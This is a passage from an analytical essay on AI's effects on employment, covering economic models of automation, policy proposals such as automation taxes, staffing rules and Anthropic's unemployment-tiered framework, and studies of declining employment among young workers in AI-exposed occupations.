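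That wage need not stay low. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also speeds up invention, the resulting growth can raise wages along with the returns to capital. In their literature review *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall if machines did essentially all work, but they are more certain that labour's share of income would fall.

Computing power may also limit how quickly AI replaces workers. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year of 250 days. Very few office workers cost that much. Korinek and Suh argue that scarce computing power earns high returns, which attract investment until the shortage ends, though they accept that this could take a long time. A shortage could therefore give workers years to adapt.

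A permanent shortage of something that nobody can manufacture, such as a mineral, would be bad for workers because it would hold back investment while automation continued. Korinek and Suh simulate this with an input that receives a tenth of all income. Even with gradual automation, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25.

People may also insist on being served by people. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do everything. Under the condition above, people would need to keep more than 10% of all tasks to stay scarce if there were nine units of machinery for each unit of labour, but only about 4% if there were 27. This seems the most promising objection, since care and teaching could plausibly fill such a share, and the share needed shrinks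 as the economy gets richer. But it depends on customers and governments continuing to pay for people when a machine is far cheaper.

The simplest objection is that American unemployment is still far below 10%, even though the period Amodei's forecast covers began in May 2026. Korinek and colleagues accept that the effects so far have been muted, which they say could mean either that the modest scenario is correct or that a more extreme one has only just begun. Current data can't settle this, because their scenarios barely differ until after 2027.

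This reply is reasonable, but it means the forecast can't be proved wrong yet. If labour's share of income is still close to 60% in 2029 and office workers' pay is keeping up with everyone else's, the extreme scenario will have failed.

### Preparing for several outcomes

Korinek drew the lesson in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that policy has to adapt as the path becomes clearer. Anthropic tried to turn this idea into a plan in June 2026, and Brookings describes it as the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals for the United States to three levels of unemployment:

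| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff, training tied to specific employers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically in every state, help for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out |
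| Above any past peak | Long-term income support, new taxes, ways to share the income from AI, more public spending on work such as care and teaching |

Before all of this, Anthropic wants better statistics, a small government unit to track AI's effects, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance, because many states' old systems broke down during the pandemic. The investment accounts also have to start early, since money put in after a collapse would have no time to grow. For the highest level of unemployment, Anthropic lists options but says it isn't ready to recommend any.

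Usefully, the monthly payment at 10% unemployment would also go to people who have searched for a first job without finding one. Unemployment insurance doesn't cover them because they have never lost a job, yet Amodei's warning was mainly about them.

Using unemployment as the main trigger is harder to defend. In the substantial scenario, AI raises output by 8.3% and displaces many office workers, but unemployment is only 4.6%, so the country would stay at Anthropic's first level. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages could fall by 85% without setting off any response. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income, but it sets no thresholds for them. A trigger that responds to any one of several measures would catch more of the possible harm but also cause more false alarms.

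Governments would also have to judge whether a rise in unemployment was temporary, and they can't do that from the unemployment rate alone while it is still rising. Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a short shock could do harm in a permanent one, because they tie people's income more closely to having a job.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that even the full set of measures might not secure stable, full employment. If unemployment reached around 10%, Anthropic would therefore support regulations and incentives to control how quickly firms displace workers. Anthropic wants these to apply to every firm, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals.

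## The case for slowing or redirecting automation

Anthropic would wait until unemployment reached 10% before slowing automation, but some people would slow it now. They think laws, taxes and contracts already shape how fast firms automate and which tasks they choose. According to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), job losses have been limited so far mostly because it is hard to change how organisations work, not because of labour law or workers' bargaining power. Employers can also use the same tool in different ways. A hospital with software that writes up nurses' notes can give its nurses more time with patients or employ fewer nurses.

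Economists usually presume that a firm should adopt any cheaper way of producing things, and that governments can then help anyone who loses out. Anyone who argues for slowing automation therefore has to explain why firms would automate more than is good for the economy as a whole.

### Costs that fall on other firms

A firm that replaces a worker keeps the savings but doesn't bear the worker's loss. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that each layoff also reduces other firms' sales, because displaced workers are customers too.

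Suppose a task costs $100 in wages and AI can do it for $30. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. The firm saves $70, and the industry loses $35 in sales. (These proportions are Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's own illustration.) Suppose also that the easiest tasks cost nothing to hand over to AI, and that the cost of handing over the next one rises by $1 for each 1% of tasks the firm has already automated. Each firm automates until the next task no longer pays:

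| Equal firms in the industry | Lost sales that fall on the firm that automates | Share of tasks each firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% |
| 10 | $3.50 | 66.5% |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% |

The firms' combined profits are highest when each automates 35% of its tasks, which is where a monopolist would stop. Competing firms automate up to 70%, at which point they earn no more than if none of them had automated. A firm that held back alone would give up the savings from automation and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

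Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose, up to $35 here. A tax on profits would not work, because the most profitable level of automation before the tax is also the most profitable after it. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would support displaced workers but leave firms' incentives unchanged.

The argument is much weaker for one industry than for the whole economy. Call-centre agents spend very little of their pay on call centres, so the $35 in lost sales is plausible only if "the industry" covers most of what people buy. At that scale, a central bank can often offset the lost spending by cutting interest rates. The loss also depends on how soon displaced workers find comparable work. If they recovered 90% of their former pay, the lost sales would be only $5. The trap is a danger mainly if AI displaces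 a great many people quickly, as Amodei fears.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a reason for slower automation that doesn't depend on lost sales. Displaced workers typically earn much less at first and recover part of the loss later, once they have retrained or changed occupation. They would like to borrow against their later earnings, but people between jobs struggle to get loans.

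Suppose installing a machine this year instead of next year costs a worker $10,000 now but, by making the economy more productive, brings the same worker $12,000 in five years. At an interest rate of 3%, the later sum is worth about $10,350 today, so installing it this year looks worthwhile. A worker who could borrow would agree, but one who can't borrow and is behind on the mortgage would rather keep the $10,000. The firm bases its decision on the interest rate, so it installs the machine too early.

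Beraja and Zorzi fitted a model of this problem to American data, including the pay of different occupations since 1980. In the model, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years under the best policy. That policy taxes investment in automation at about 5% at first and 7% after a decade, then lowers the tax to roughly zero by year 25, when most of the workers who will move have done so.

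The overall gain is modest, equivalent to 0.20% more spending, or about $80 a year for someone who spends $40,000. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain was 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to how they set up the model.

A government could instead give displaced workers money, which would deal with the borrowing problem directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 per worker to help as much as the tax does, and that the total would far exceed the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Slowing automation is partly a substitute for support that governments don't provide. It may also be worthwhile where they do provide it, since the 2022 draft found important gains even alongside generous social insurance.

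### Taxes that favour machines

Firms may also automate too much because the tax code rewards them for it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated effective tax rates, which take account of deductions and allowances:

| What the tax falls on | Effective US rate |
|---|---|
| Labour | 25.5–33.5% |
| Software and equipment in 2000 | About 20% |
| Software and equipment in the 2010s | About 10% |
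| Software and equipment after the 2017 tax reform | About 5% |

About half of the fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

Suppose an employer pays $100 for a job, of which $28 goes in tax, and the worker would not do it for less than the remaining $72. A machine can do the job for $95, almost none of it tax. The employer saves $5 by buying the machine, and the government loses $28 in tax. The country has spent $95 on work that someone would have done for $72. Taxes affect the choice most when a machine, like this one, is barely cheaper than the worker. If the machine cost $40, the employer would buy it under almost any tax system.

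Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4%. If Congress left those taxes alone, the best remedy would be a 10.15% tax on automation. Firms would then replace people only where doing so cut costs by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. An automation tax differs from a tax on all machines because a better version of a machine that already does a job displaces nobody. In one of the reforms they consider, the best policy combines an automation tax with a slightly lower tax on capital.

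Critics doubt that automation does so little good. The Tax Foundation, a tax-policy think tank, objects that the example of supermarket self-checkouts leaves out what cashiers can produce elsewhere once machines take over their work. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, argued that raising taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, whom Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite, found that American counties more exposed to faster tax deductions for equipment had 2% more employment and no change in wages. That finding counts against higher taxes on equipment in general, but less against a tax on automation alone, since much equipment doesn't replace workers.

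### Rules about who does the work

Brookings sorts current policy proposals into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation without discouraging the use of AI in general, and "steers" influence employers' and workers' choices. "Buffers", such as unemployment insurance, reduce the harm of losing work. "Shifts", such as a shorter working week or a public wealth fund, change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth. Of the four, brakes and steers are meant to act before anyone loses a job.

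The most direct brake is a law that a person must do a job. In 2025 Illinois prohibited the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of laws that unions had sponsored or supported. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) summarises their terms:

| Law | Main term |
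|---|---|
| SB 947 | Employers may not use AI to discipline or dismiss workers without human oversight and corroborating data |
| AB 1979 | Licensed health professionals, not AI, make the decisions in clinical practice |
| SB 928 | California State University may not replace its faculty with AI |
| AB 2148 | Employees and contractors of public schools must be people |
| AB 1609 | Businesses must provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request |

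Other laws restrict surveillance at work and add information about AI to layoff notices. The laws are too new to have had a measurable effect on employment.

As the federation describes it, SB 947, which its supporters call the No AI Bosses Act, restricts the use of AI to decide whom to fire. A company could still close a department because AI can do its work, as long as a person made the decision. AB 1609 would do more for the customer-support agents in the earlier example. Even if AI could handle every call, the firm would still need about 20 of its 100 agents if a fifth of callers asked for a person, and more at busy times.

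*A people-first vision for the future of work* (Friedler, Booth and colleagues, 2026) calls for minimum staffing levels in teaching and care, with public funding to pay for the staff. Air traffic control and nuclear power plants already have such minimums, and many states limit the number of children per teacher in child care and the first years of school. Under such a rule, an employer can adopt any AI that helps its staff but can't save money by cutting staff below the minimum. The idea makes most sense where having enough people is part of the service, as in a small class, and would be hard to defend for work like proofreading.

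### Bargaining and consultation

Unions can negotiate limits on AI that suit a particular kind of work. Hollywood screenwriters won the best-known limits in 2023, after a strike of nearly five months. Under their contract, AI output does not count as literary material, so a writer who reworks an AI draft doesn't lose credit or pay. Studios may not require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they provide was generated by AI. These terms protect writers on the scripts studios commission, but they don't require studios to commission as many scripts as before.

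Few other workers could win such a contract. Just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to a union, and Brookings found that the occupations most exposed to AI are the least unionised.

Workers can also influence a tool by helping to design it. At a union meeting in Cleveland, utility workers described software that sent them on inefficient routes down unsafe streets, because nobody had designed it for their work. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE designed an app that makes it easier for room attendants to report problems such as missing supplies. Friedler and colleagues, who describe both cases, give no figures for the app's effect on jobs or pay. They criticise the federal rule on consulting communities about high-impact AI, because the consultation comes too late for workers to shape the system. They propose bringing government,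 employers and unions together at the design stage.

### Taxes and tools that change what firms choose

Governments have little experience taxing automation. Beraja and Zorzi mention South Korea, which reduced its tax credits for investment in automation, and Nevada, which put an excise tax on autonomous vehicles. Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers.

American legislators have begun to propose such taxes. New York lawmakers have introduced bills to tax companies that replace workers, or to deny those companies subsidies. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced a federal tax on large AI companies, which would pay for a new agency to create jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) presents the tax partly as a way to offset the existing tax break for automating a job.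 Fortune (2026) compares it with Senator Ron Wyden's idea of changing how the tax code treats AI data centres and Senator Elizabeth Warren's idea of taxing AI companies partly on the energy their data centres use.

Casar's bill would tax tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use. Tokens are easy to count, but a token tax falls just as heavily on software that writes a nurse's notes as on a system that replaces the nurse. A tax on AI's energy use would be even less closely tied to job losses. Both taxes could raise money for displaced workers, but they would do little to steer firms from AI that replaces workers to AI that assists them.

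According to Brookings, Acemoglu, Autor and their MIT colleague Simon Johnson want governments to steer firms more directly, using purchasing, taxes and public investment to encourage AI that makes workers more valuable. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo add that research on automation can crowd out inventions that would help workers more, which would justify redirecting research even if taxes were set perfectly.

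It is hard to tell in advance which tools deserve the subsidy. An AI system that gives support agents line-by-line instructions helps them do the job but, by Autor and Thompson's reasoning, may also lower their pay.

### Sanders's proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants much stronger limits on AI. On 2 December 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency that could eliminate many millions of jobs. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can formally declare one. The speech therefore changed no law, but it showed what Sanders intends to do when Democrats take control of Congress in January. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he will reintroduce a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

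Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what Korinek and Suh call AGI. The bill's proposed pause would last until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders is set to chair the committee that handles labour, which will let him hold hearings, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

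As employment policy, the bill targets the most extreme scenarios. It would hold back systems that could do nearly everything, but the support firm could keep replacing its human agents with models already on sale.

Two of Sanders's other ideas are more closely tied to jobs. According to Gizmodo, his moratorium on new AI data centres would last until Congress had met several conditions, including policies to prevent job displacement. He has also promised a "robot tax" on large corporations that replace workers. When the Washington Examiner asked about timing, he answered, "Not tomorrow, but we will" (*Sanders plans 'robot tax' legislation to save jobs from AI*, 2025). In a report supporting the tax, his staff warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, noted that the staff had used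 ChatGPT to model the losses, which is a poor basis for a tax.

*Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (Sataua, 2026) describes another bill, proposed by Sanders and Representative Mark Takano, for a 32-hour week with no cut in weekly pay. For someone who now works 40 hours, that would raise the cost of each hour by 25%. The bill would spread the remaining work among more people, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to automate, which could work against the other bills.

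### What slowing down would cost

All of these measures give up some output, but the amounts differ widely. Under a 10.15% automation tax, a firm would forgo at most about $10 on a job that costs $100 when a worker does it, because the firm would still adopt any machine that saved more. A staffing rule would block even a machine that could do the job for $20, forgoing $80. That loss may be worth accepting to keep a good teacher, but a ban on AI therapists also affects people who can't afford a human therapist.

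Work can also move abroad if it doesn't have to be done locally. A support firm, for example, can answer Californians' calls from almost anywhere. AB 1609, as the federation summarises it, requires a human representative but not one based in California, so some of the jobs it saves may be overseas. A tax on automation by American firms would likewise help foreign competitors unless it also applied to those competitors' US sales. Measures to slow automation are safest for services that have to be local, such as schools and hospitals, and most of the new state laws cover those services.

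A general tax on automation is also hard to define. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing machines in tasks where people have a comparative advantage, but tax inspectors can't observe comparative advantage. A tax on layoffs is easier to define, but it would miss a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, and a new company that uses AI from the start and never hires anyone. California's law on school staff doesn't need to define automation because it specifies who must do the job. SB 947 has a similar weakness to the taxes, since "human oversight" could mean a manager who approves every recommendation without reading it.

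Supporters can answer that the current tax code already influences automation without defining it. Brookings, in its summary of the study by Acemoglu and colleagues, highlights reducing bonus depreciation, the rule that lets firms deduct much of an investment immediately. This change would need no new definition and would remove an existing distortion, though the county evidence suggests it could also eliminate some jobs.

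The research gives only conditional support to a robot tax. Acemoglu and colleagues find no need for one once taxes on labour and capital are set correctly, unless the labour market works worse for some tasks than for others. Beraja and Zorzi's case for a temporary tax depends on workers being unable to borrow. Earlier studies, including one by Costinot and Werning, justified a tax as a way to reduce inequality, with some loss of efficiency. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, and suggests this could happen soon.

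A government could watch for that last condition by tracking how many office workers move into manual jobs and what they earn there. It would need wage records that include occupations. Palagashvili, who expects gradual change, has also asked Congress to provide such records.

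## Whether AI has already reduced employment

The case for slowing automation would be more urgent if AI had already put many people out of work. Most economists who have studied this find no sign of it in overall American employment. They disagree about whether AI explains the weaker employment of workers in their early twenties in the occupations it could affect most. Remote work, interest rates and a general slowdown in hiring also changed those workers' prospects at about the same time, and much of the research is about separating the effects of AI from the effects of these other changes.

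### The payroll evidence

The best-known evidence that AI may be hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It first appeared in August 2025, and a revision in August 2026 added data up to June 2026. The study uses records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month.

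The records include workers' ages and most of their job titles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues match the titles to occupations and sort the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the scores of Eloundou and colleagues. They also use Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish requests to do a task from requests for help with one.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10% in the other three.

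The study's headline figure compares those last two changes. If the more exposed and less exposed occupations each started with 100 young workers in 2022, the more exposed ones would now have 89 and the others 110. The more exposed occupations would be 21 workers, or 19%, short of the 110 they needed to keep pace.

Of those 21 workers, 11 are a fall in employment and the other ten are growth that the exposed occupations missed, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The measure can also count one person twice. If a graduate can't find work as a junior programmer and becomes a care assistant instead, employment is one lower in the exposed occupations and one higher in the others. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only about 2%.

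Young workers are also too few to change total employment much. They make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and none of the people affected found other work, the loss would be at most about 1.2% of the sample's employment (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The shortfall for young workers has widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. Separation rates fell after 2022, at least as much for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed.

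The best clue that AI is involved comes from the Claude data. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do the task, but showed no similar pattern where they mostly use it as an aid. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations where the first kind of use was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much occupations typically differ). Among workers over 40, the difference was less than one point. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and courses more easily than knowledge they gain through practice, which would explain why experience protects workers.

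Pay has changed much less than employment. The data cover only base pay, however, so they would miss smaller bonuses or grants of shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused, and test them rigorously. The main weakness is that ADP's clients may not represent the country well. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed group in the ADP sample, but only two points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional services, information and finance, where the gap is more than 20 points in both. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights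 the survey may explain part of the difference.

The estimates that allow for each firm's own ups and downs have also become less stable. In the 2025 version, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by roughly 11% compared with the least exposed group at the same firm. With the revised data and the same rules for choosing firms, the fall is about 5%, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed group held up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write in their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

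### Young against old, exposed against the rest

Government records show a similar decline. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds from employers' records in each state. These data give workers' ages and industries but not their occupations, so the paper measures an industry's exposure to AI by the jobs its workers typically do. In the most exposed fifth of industry and state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it was stable in less exposed industries.

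A fall among young workers in exposed industries could have causes that affect all young workers or everyone in those industries. A triple difference removes both. It compares young workers with older ones, exposed jobs with other jobs, and the period before a change with the period after. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, calculated it from the same government records for the recent period and for two earlier recessions and their aftermaths. Their figures are changes in the logarithm of employment, which are close to percentage changes when they are small:

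| Group | 2001 recession | 2008–09 recession | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Ages 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| **Triple difference** | **−0.168** | **−0.193** | **−0.178** |

In the last column, young workers in exposed industries did worse than other young workers by 0.225 (−0.143 − 0.082). For older workers, the gap was only about 0.047. Subtracting the older workers' gap from the young workers' gap leaves 0.178, which means young people's employment in exposed industries is about 16% lower than it would be if their gap had matched that of older workers.

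The two recessions produced almost the same result before generative AI existed, so a triple difference of this size can't by itself show that AI is the cause. But the recent figure is unusual for a period without a recession. In most other periods without one between 2004 and 2019, the triple difference was between −0.084 and +0.083. Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both recessions, whereas recently their employment seems to have grown slightly. We would expect that if AI replaced beginners but not experienced staff, although the growth is small enough to be due to chance.

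Meng and Chen also tested how often a gap this large would appear if they shuffled the exposure labels at random. It appeared about 0.2% of the time when they shuffled the labels among all industries, but about 12% of the time when they shuffled them only within broad sectors. Much of the pattern could therefore come from differences between sectors, and anything that hurt young workers in a sector such as finance might look like an effect of AI.

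The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, gives weaker support. Meng and Chen find a triple difference of −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026, but almost nothing before that. Young people's employment in exposed occupations was unchanged, while their employment elsewhere grew by about 8%. The estimate shrinks to −0.020, indistinguishable from zero, when each occupation in each state counts equally instead of being weighted by its number of workers. A large fall among Californian software developers, for example, would affect the weighted estimate much more than the unweighted one. The estimate from employers' records does not shrink in this way.

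These records leave some doubt about whether employment fell because firms hired less or because they lost more workers. Tucker finds that reduced hiring was the main cause. Meng and Chen find the same if they count only hires who are still employed at the end of the quarter. If they count every hire, the fall in employment is the same, but separations seem to explain most of it, because someone who starts and leaves within the same quarter counts as both a hire and a separation.

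### Firms that adopted AI

Employment in jobs exposed to AI could fall for reasons unrelated to AI use, so some researchers compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter once it advertises for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, employing about 16% of the workers in the data. In the latest version of the study, from May 2026, junior employment at these firms fell about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023. Senior employment kept growing as before. Junior hiring slowed sharply, and fewer juniors left.

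The content of junior jobs changed too. After 2023, adopters' advertisements for junior positions became less likely to include tasks that AI can do, with no similar change in advertisements for senior positions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also finds that firms shifted junior hiring between kinds of jobs and that they redesigned the jobs themselves, a change that employment counts would not show.

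The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much, so it is hard to explain simply as AI replacing workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If those firms expected too much of AI, they may start hiring juniors again. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also have reduced junior employment for other reasons, such as having hired too many people during the pandemic. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger report that junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms in the two years before adoption.

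Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and law, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Young people's employment fell in several of these occupations, as in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2% on total hours at these workplaces or on the earnings of workers who use chatbots.

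The survey data also imply that AI adoption by employers would explain less than a quarter of the decline in young people's share of employment, and possibly none of it. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. The largest effect consistent with the data would lower young workers' share of employment by 0.33 percentage points at those workplaces, or 0.14 points across all workplaces (0.43 × 0.33). The actual fall was about 0.6 points.

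One reason may be that chatbots also create work. At workplaces with their own AI initiatives, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced, and most users said they spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. But about 40% of workers used chatbots even where employers did nothing to support it, which makes the comparison between the two kinds of workplace less sharp. The comparison would also miss any drop in hiring at employers that hadn't adopted AI but expected it to reduce the number of people they needed. And the data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they do now.

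The strongest evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from a study of programmers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of American programmers. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. All the firms were already GitHub customers and had regular contract reviews. The review schedules were set before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or late was close to chance. A firm could add Copilot much more easily during a review, because its lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting.

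A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Raymond and Dillon attribute the whole difference to the firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, and estimate that it cut technical hiring at those firms by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced engineers didn't change, although firms wanted more experience and more advanced degrees. Separations didn't change either.

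Firms that adopted Copilot early were already hiring faster, which would distort a simpler comparison. This may be why an earlier study by Baird and colleagues linked Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

The American and Danish results conflict less than they seem to. A fall of 16 hires a quarter is small for firms that average 8,000 employees, and Raymond and Dillon find no change in the number of technical staff after a year. A similar effect on young programmers could be hard to detect in Denmark, where the estimates for single occupations are imprecise. Coding assistants are among the most successful AI products so far, so AI may affect programmers more than, say, teachers.

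Even so, lower hiring at these firms doesn't establish that fewer programmers have jobs. Some of the people they turned away may have found work at smaller firms. But adopters may have taken business from their rivals, which would then need fewer programmers.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, young workers in exposed jobs should have started to fall behind after November 2022. Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before then, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same in ADP's longer records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because knowledge workers could keep working through the pandemic. Their relative employment has since fallen about 30 points.

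Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic boom. By November 2022, exposed jobs were back where they had started. A simple correction would have stopped there, but they fell another 17 points, which is a good reason to doubt that the pandemic boom explains everything. However, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT appeared. The first 13 points took a little over two years, or about five points a year, and the next 17 took about three and a half years, which is slightly slower. AI may have prolonged a decline that would otherwise have ended, or whatever caused the earlier decline may have continued.

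### Remote work

Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation because it affects nearly the same occupations as AI. Beginners learn less and need more supervision when their colleagues work from home, so firms with remote staff have a reason to prefer experienced workers.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. An increase of two standard deviations in AI exposure, considered alone, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of hires going to juniors by 2025. Remote work alone predicted about the same fall. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared. They also cite an estimate by Emanuel and colleagues that remote work explains 64% of the rise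 in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the test on the ADP records and got the opposite result. When they considered AI exposure alone, an increase of one standard deviation predicted a fall of 1.1 percentage points in the junior share of hires by 2025. The predicted fall grew to 1.5 points when they included remote work. They also found a decline among young workers in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

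The difference probably comes from the data. Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and define a junior mainly by position, while the ADP records come from payrolls and define a junior by age. Because AI exposure and remote work are so closely correlated (0.77, where 1 would mean that they rank occupations identically), modest differences in data can change which one appears responsible. The two causes may also work together. Schubert's *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) argues that remote work built up skills and management practices that made firms more likely to adopt AI. If so, an estimate that removes the effect of remote work may also remove some of AI's effect.

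### Interest rates, education and slow hiring

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that higher rates could explain the decline in young workers' employment. In the ADP records, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI, which stays at about 18 percentage points. However, that measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries such as construction, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks explain up to a quarter of the decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, so they are unlikely to explain the most recent part of the decline.

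Accounting for education makes more difference. The same 18-point gap falls to nine points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. In another version of their sample, the gap falls from 19 points to six, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

How to read this depends on why graduates are doing worse. If the pandemic harmed their education, the smaller figure is closer to the effect of AI. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, allowing for education removes part of that effect. Few occupations with similar shares of graduates can be compared, because none of the least exposed occupations has more than 35% graduates. But young workers have also fallen behind in exposed occupations that employ few graduates, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

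A general slowdown in hiring, whatever its cause, would hurt young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. *Class of 2026*, a report from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, calls the low hiring rate a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. Rodgers and Kassens, in the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, compared weak overall demand with other possible causes, including growing demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attributed about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for those skills. If they are right, AI harms young applicants by leading employers to require more of them, even if it doesn't do the work they would have been hired to do.

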